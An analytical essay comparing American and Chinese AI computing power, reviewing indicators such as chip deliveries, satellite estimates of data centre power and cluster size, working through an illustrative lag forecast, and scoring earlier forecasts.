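Countries' AI computing power is hard to compare, even for researchers with no stake in the answer. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, compared countries' AI clusters using Epoch AI's data. They treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because these cover only verified systems, and they left China out of their chart of planned clusters through 2030.

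### Nine alternatives

| Indicator | Who publishes it | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered, adjusted for quality | Epoch AI; ChinaTalk adds smuggled and rented chips | 3–4 months from sale to operation, plus training time |
| Output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Epoch AI | Projections to 2030 |
| Power in use at named AI sites | Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis | 2–3 years |
| Time from request to connection | Grid researchers in the US; Epoch AI for some Chinese sites | 1–4 years |
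| Largest single cluster | Epoch AI | 1–2 years |
| Research computing per developer | Epoch AI, stock-market filings | About one generation of models |
| Rental prices | SMM, news reports | Not at all |
| Capability lag | Epoch AI, CAISI | Not at all |
| Time between major releases | Anyone can count it | One release |

### Chips and memory

Chip deliveries measure the computing power that reaches a country's developers, but counts in H100-equivalents leave out memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but about the same memory bandwidth, so it counts as half an H100 even for work that depends on memory. This omission matters more than it used to because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei now supplies China with more AI computing power by rated speed than Nvidia does.

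Leaving chips out causes larger errors, since China's total is about 1 million H100e without smuggled and rented chips and 2.8 million with them.

Investment plans and rental contracts indicate future computing power earlier than deliveries do. Chan told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But governments can quickly overturn such plans. In late October 2026, ServerNews, a Russian technology site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the computing power China rents abroad would grow from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Less than a month later, the US government restricted these rentals.

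HBM output is an earlier indicator than chip output, because chipmakers need the memory before they can finish a chip. It also helps check chip counts. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how the group calculates the memory, packaging and wafers its chip estimates would require, then compares those amounts with analysts' estimates of supply.

HBM alone would be a misleading indicator because it would miss the half of Huawei's 2026 chips that use slower memory. It would also make Huawei seem to be catching up quickly, because Nvidia's lead in HBM is shrinking even though its lead in computing power per gigabyte is growing. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as all Chinese suppliers made, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

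### AI sites seen from above

Announced capacity is a poor guide to operating capacity. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres, is due to exceed 9 GW by 2029, but 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Satellite images and permits are harder to inflate than announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public listings of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy, and treats satellite images as an independent check on them.

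Epoch AI uses the images to count cooling units and their fans. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment is usually on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI uses the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the units can remove, and from this works out the power of the computing equipment. If it doesn't know which chips are inside, it assumes the mix that the owner had bought about a quarter earlier.

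Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the type of cooler can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

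Counting buildings would overstate the AI computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three zones, but the northern ones had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of equipment, and signs such as blurred fan blades showed that the cooling was running in three of them.

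Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then lowers its estimate for the four buildings to about 217 MW, because only about 76% of racks in the area hold equipment. Of that, 170 MW was running in November. Cottier and Bye estimate that this 170 MW corresponds to about 113,000 Ascend chips, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30–79%, and most of its sites are American. Adding up sites by country would therefore undercount China. Forecasts have the same bias, because Chinese permits are harder to find. Horinger's projection for 2028 rests on a single building under construction, though an unconfirmed report mentions as many as 50 buildings in a later phase. Trackers also disagree about American sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's New Carlisle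 campus first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

### Connection times and the largest cluster

The time from requesting a grid connection to receiving it measures how quickly a country can turn spare electricity into running chips. It can forecast delays where power is short, as in parts of the US, but is of little use where developers are waiting for chips. Queue data include many speculative requests, and averages over finished projects leave out those still waiting, so construction times are easier to observe. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports construction times from just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. Horinger's buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation, and a similar one at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. These Chinese sites did not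 open unusually quickly despite abundant electricity, though a chip shortage could have delayed their opening even if construction was faster.

The largest single cluster limits the size of a training run in one place. According to Epoch AI, the record for a cluster's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. The difference matches the roughly 40% annual improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency, so megawatts alone understate how fast computing power is growing at the largest sites.

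One of China's largest known sites is a campus at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which ByteDance may be using. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts its capacity at 123,000 H100e in October 2026 and projects 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. American sites passed 123,000 between September 2024 and February 2025, and 388,000 between October and December 2025. The largest Chinese sites are therefore 20 to 26 months behind, and would still be 18 to 24 months behind in 2027 if the projection holds.

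The gap between models is much shorter than that. Developers can spread experiments over several sites, and they can train a good model without the world's largest cluster. The projected Ulanqab cluster could complete a run of about 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at a third of its rated speed.

Chinese developers may also be using larger clusters abroad. Epoch AI's table includes a site at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, that has had 280,000 H100e since January 2026, but lists no user for it. If a Chinese company rents most of it, the largest cluster available to Chinese developers is over twice as large as the one at Ulanqab.

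### Developers, prices and releases

The computing power each developer uses for research is the input most closely tied to capability, because it leaves out chips that serve users or rank videos. Few companies disclose it, however. MiniMax and Z.ai did in their stock-market filings, but Alibaba and ByteDance, which probably have more chips, also use them for many other purposes.

This indicator could become more important as AI systems do more of the research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and argues that it will increasingly become an advantage in speed, since more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. AI Futures Project reached a similar view from a model in which AI multiplies the pool of top researchers by a thousand but progress becomes only 25 times as fast, because the researchers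 have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

Comparing rental prices for the same chip on the same terms in both countries would show where usable chips are currently scarcer. The comparison would be hard to inflate, but nobody seems to publish one regularly. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that computing power cost Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without export controls. Rental prices can also change for reasons that have little to do with progress, such as a new rule that drives tenants out of a region.

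The capability lag is the quantity being forecast, so measurements of it serve as a starting point and a way to score forecasts. Published estimates vary widely. *The US-China AI war heats up*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that Stanford University researchers concluded in 2026 that China had "nearly erased" the American lead. In November, Dan Wang, writing in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, put the lead at six to nine months and said the United States had about seven times as much computing power as China. A forecast should name the benchmarks that will be used to score it.

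The time between major releases helps to explain why the lag jumps about. Suppose that each new Chinese model is L months behind on the day of its release and the next one arrives T months later. The lag grows by a month every month until then, so it averages

L + T ÷ 2

If the time between releases (T) rises from six months to twelve, the average lag grows by three months and the peak by six, even if every model is as close to the frontier on release as before. Moonshot expects roughly this slowdown if it loses its overseas computing. One company's delay changes the national lag only if no other Chinese developer releases a comparable model in the meantime. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could be up to nine months behind now that access to chips, foreign clouds and American models' answers is tightening.

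### A worked two-year forecast

Because converting a ratio of chips directly into a lag gives answers that are too long, a forecaster does better to start from today's measured lag and use the formula only for the change:

lag in two years = lag now + 12 × ln(R₂ ÷ R₁) ÷ ln(7.5)

R₁ is today's ratio of the leader's computing power for frontier work to the follower's, and R₂ is the same ratio in two years. The 7.5 is the yearly growth factor for effective computing power, which combines more chips with better methods. Each doubling of the ratio adds about four months to the leader's lead. The shortcut assumes that copying and efficiency keep helping the follower as much as they do now.

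The numbers in this example are invented. Country A has 28 million H100e and country B has 4 million. Each uses 30% of this for frontier work, so R₁ is 7. B is six months behind. In two years, A will need 0.5 kW per H100e, and B will need 1.25 kW because its chips are less efficient. The last column shows the forecast lag as each input varies across its range while the others stay at their central values.

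| Input in two years (invented) | Low | Central | High | Forecast lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's chips, million H100e | 90 | 120 | 150 | 5.5–6.1 |
| A's power for AI sites, GW | 40 | 50 | 60 | 4.8–7.2 |
| A's share for frontier work | 25% | 30% | 35% | 5.0–7.0 |
| B's chips, million H100e | 8 | 14 | 24 | 2.9–9.5 |
| B's power for AI sites, GW | 20 | 40 | 60 | 6.1 |
| B's share for frontier work | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3.1–8.5 |
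| Lag now, months | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4.1–9.1 |

In the central case, A has 120 million H100e but power for only 100 million, while B has power for 32 million but only 14 million H100e. With 30% of usable compute going to frontier work, A has 30 million H100e for that work and B has 4.2 million. The ratio is 7.1, almost the same as today, and the forecast lag is 6.1 months.

B's chip supply has the largest effect on the estimated lag, changing it by more than six months across its range. The share of its chips that B uses for frontier work has the second-largest effect, because a government could order its companies to pool their chips. A's power supply changes the lag by 2.4 months. B's power supply makes no difference at the central estimate of its chip supply, but it would if B got 24 million chips. Those chips would need 30 GW, and with only 20 GW the lag would be 5.3 months instead of 2.9.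 The electricity argument therefore matters for A now, and for B only if its chip supply is high.

Setting every input to its most extreme value gives a range from B leading by more than four months to B trailing by 17 months. That overstates the uncertainty, since the inputs are unlikely all to err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the forecaster can square how far each input shifts the central forecast, add the squares and take the square root of the sum. The range then runs from B trailing by about 1 month to B trailing by about 11. This range is wide, but a narrower one would mostly reflect overconfidence about B's chips.

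Policy is the largest source of uncertainty about China's access to chips. Suppose China ends 2027 with the 1.8 million H100e it had at home in early 2026 plus two years of Huawei output at the 2026 rate, for a total of about 3.6 million. Renting another 2.8 million abroad would raise the total 1.8-fold, which the formula converts to about three and a half months of lag. Much of this depends on the November rule on remote access and on Beijing's decisions about the H200s in Hong Kong.

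The conversion rate is also uncertain. Each doubling of the ratio could be worth nine months instead of four if better methods stopped spreading between the countries. A war or blockade around Taiwan would invalidate all the ranges. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to semiconductor supply shocks.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The best-known forecast based on computing power, made by AI Futures Project in 2025, put China three to six months behind through 2028. In the second half of 2026, the lag was three to five months by Epoch AI's index and Raschka's count of open-weight models, which is within the forecast. It was six to eight months by CAISI's tests and eight to ten by private benchmarks. The forecast has been roughly right so far, though it may slightly understate China's lag.

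The forecast's reasoning has been less accurate than its answer. The forecasters expected China to begin pooling its chips in 2026, which it has not done. They also expected China to keep about 15% of the world's advanced chips. That is close to ChinaTalk's count when rented chips are included, but well above the roughly 10% located inside China. They were right that companies learn each other's methods quickly. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

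A simpler forecast would have done about as well. The lag in Epoch AI's index had averaged seven months since 2023, and a 2025 prediction that it would stay there would have been within the range of 2026 estimates. A model of chips and power has to beat that baseline to merit much trust, and two years of data are too few to show whether any model does.

Forecasts based on power are harder to score, because few come with dates. When Huang said in November 2025 that China would "win the AI race", he gave no deadline. Musk's prediction in January 2026 of a surplus of chips outside China was more specific, but it hasn't come true so far. Some American companies have run short of power, but buyers were still bidding up the price of chips in 2026, and the largest American sites kept growing. The biggest had 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and about 1.1 million by November 2026.

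Newspapers still make the power-based forecast, usually with more care. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, suggest that China's building of power plants could help it narrow the gap. That is possible, but by the reasoning of the worked example, China would first need many more chips. AI Futures Project thought energy would not be a big obstacle for the US by 2027–28, but that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s. Under *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a LessWrong commenter who writes as one of those forecasters sees a "very serious chance" of China overtaking the US after 2030, arguing that China may master the most advanced lithography by then and that American power shortages will worsen.

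CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match training runs on about 100,000 GPUs, as xAI was doing in Memphis, and could possibly keep pace as runs grew towards 300,000–500,000. Horinger now has more than 100,000 chips, but xAI reached that number in September 2024. No known site in China is near 300,000, while the largest American site has over a million H100e. The forecast that China could keep pace has held only if Chinese developers use clusters abroad.

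Blablová and Rahman predicted in July 2025 that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for at least the next few years. Consistent with this, Alibaba and ByteDance have since trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It was harder to predict how many Western chips Beijing and Washington would let Chinese developers have.

Forecasts for individual sites have been the most accurate, though they were also the easiest to make. Around June 2026, Epoch AI projected 820,000 H100e at New Carlisle by late June, 1.1 million at Colossus 2 by July and 1.0 million at Abilene by November. Its later estimates for the three sites are 818,000, about 1.1 million and 1,019,000. The projections covered at most five months and only sites already under construction, and Epoch AI made both the projections and the later estimates.

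Estimates for Chinese sites are less settled. The June table listed Alibaba's Zhangbei site at 130,000 H100e, but in November Cottier and Bye thought only Ulanqab and Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000.

### A checklist for new comparisons

1. Check the unit. Gigawatts are not terawatt-hours, and an EFLOPS figure means little without its number format.
2. Find out whether the number counts things that are running, things that exist or things that someone has announced.
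3. Check that both countries' figures have the same date and cover the same equipment, including batteries, rented chips and smuggled ones.
4. For chips, ask whether the figure goes by location, owner or user.
5. Suppose the number doubled overnight, and ask whether the country's best developers could train a better model within two years. If they would still be waiting for something else, look for a figure on that instead.
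6. Convert the comparison into a lag for today. A measure that puts the wrong country ahead now needs a good reason why it will do better later.
7. Trace the number to whoever first published it, and look for a range. If several articles lead back to one source, count them as one.
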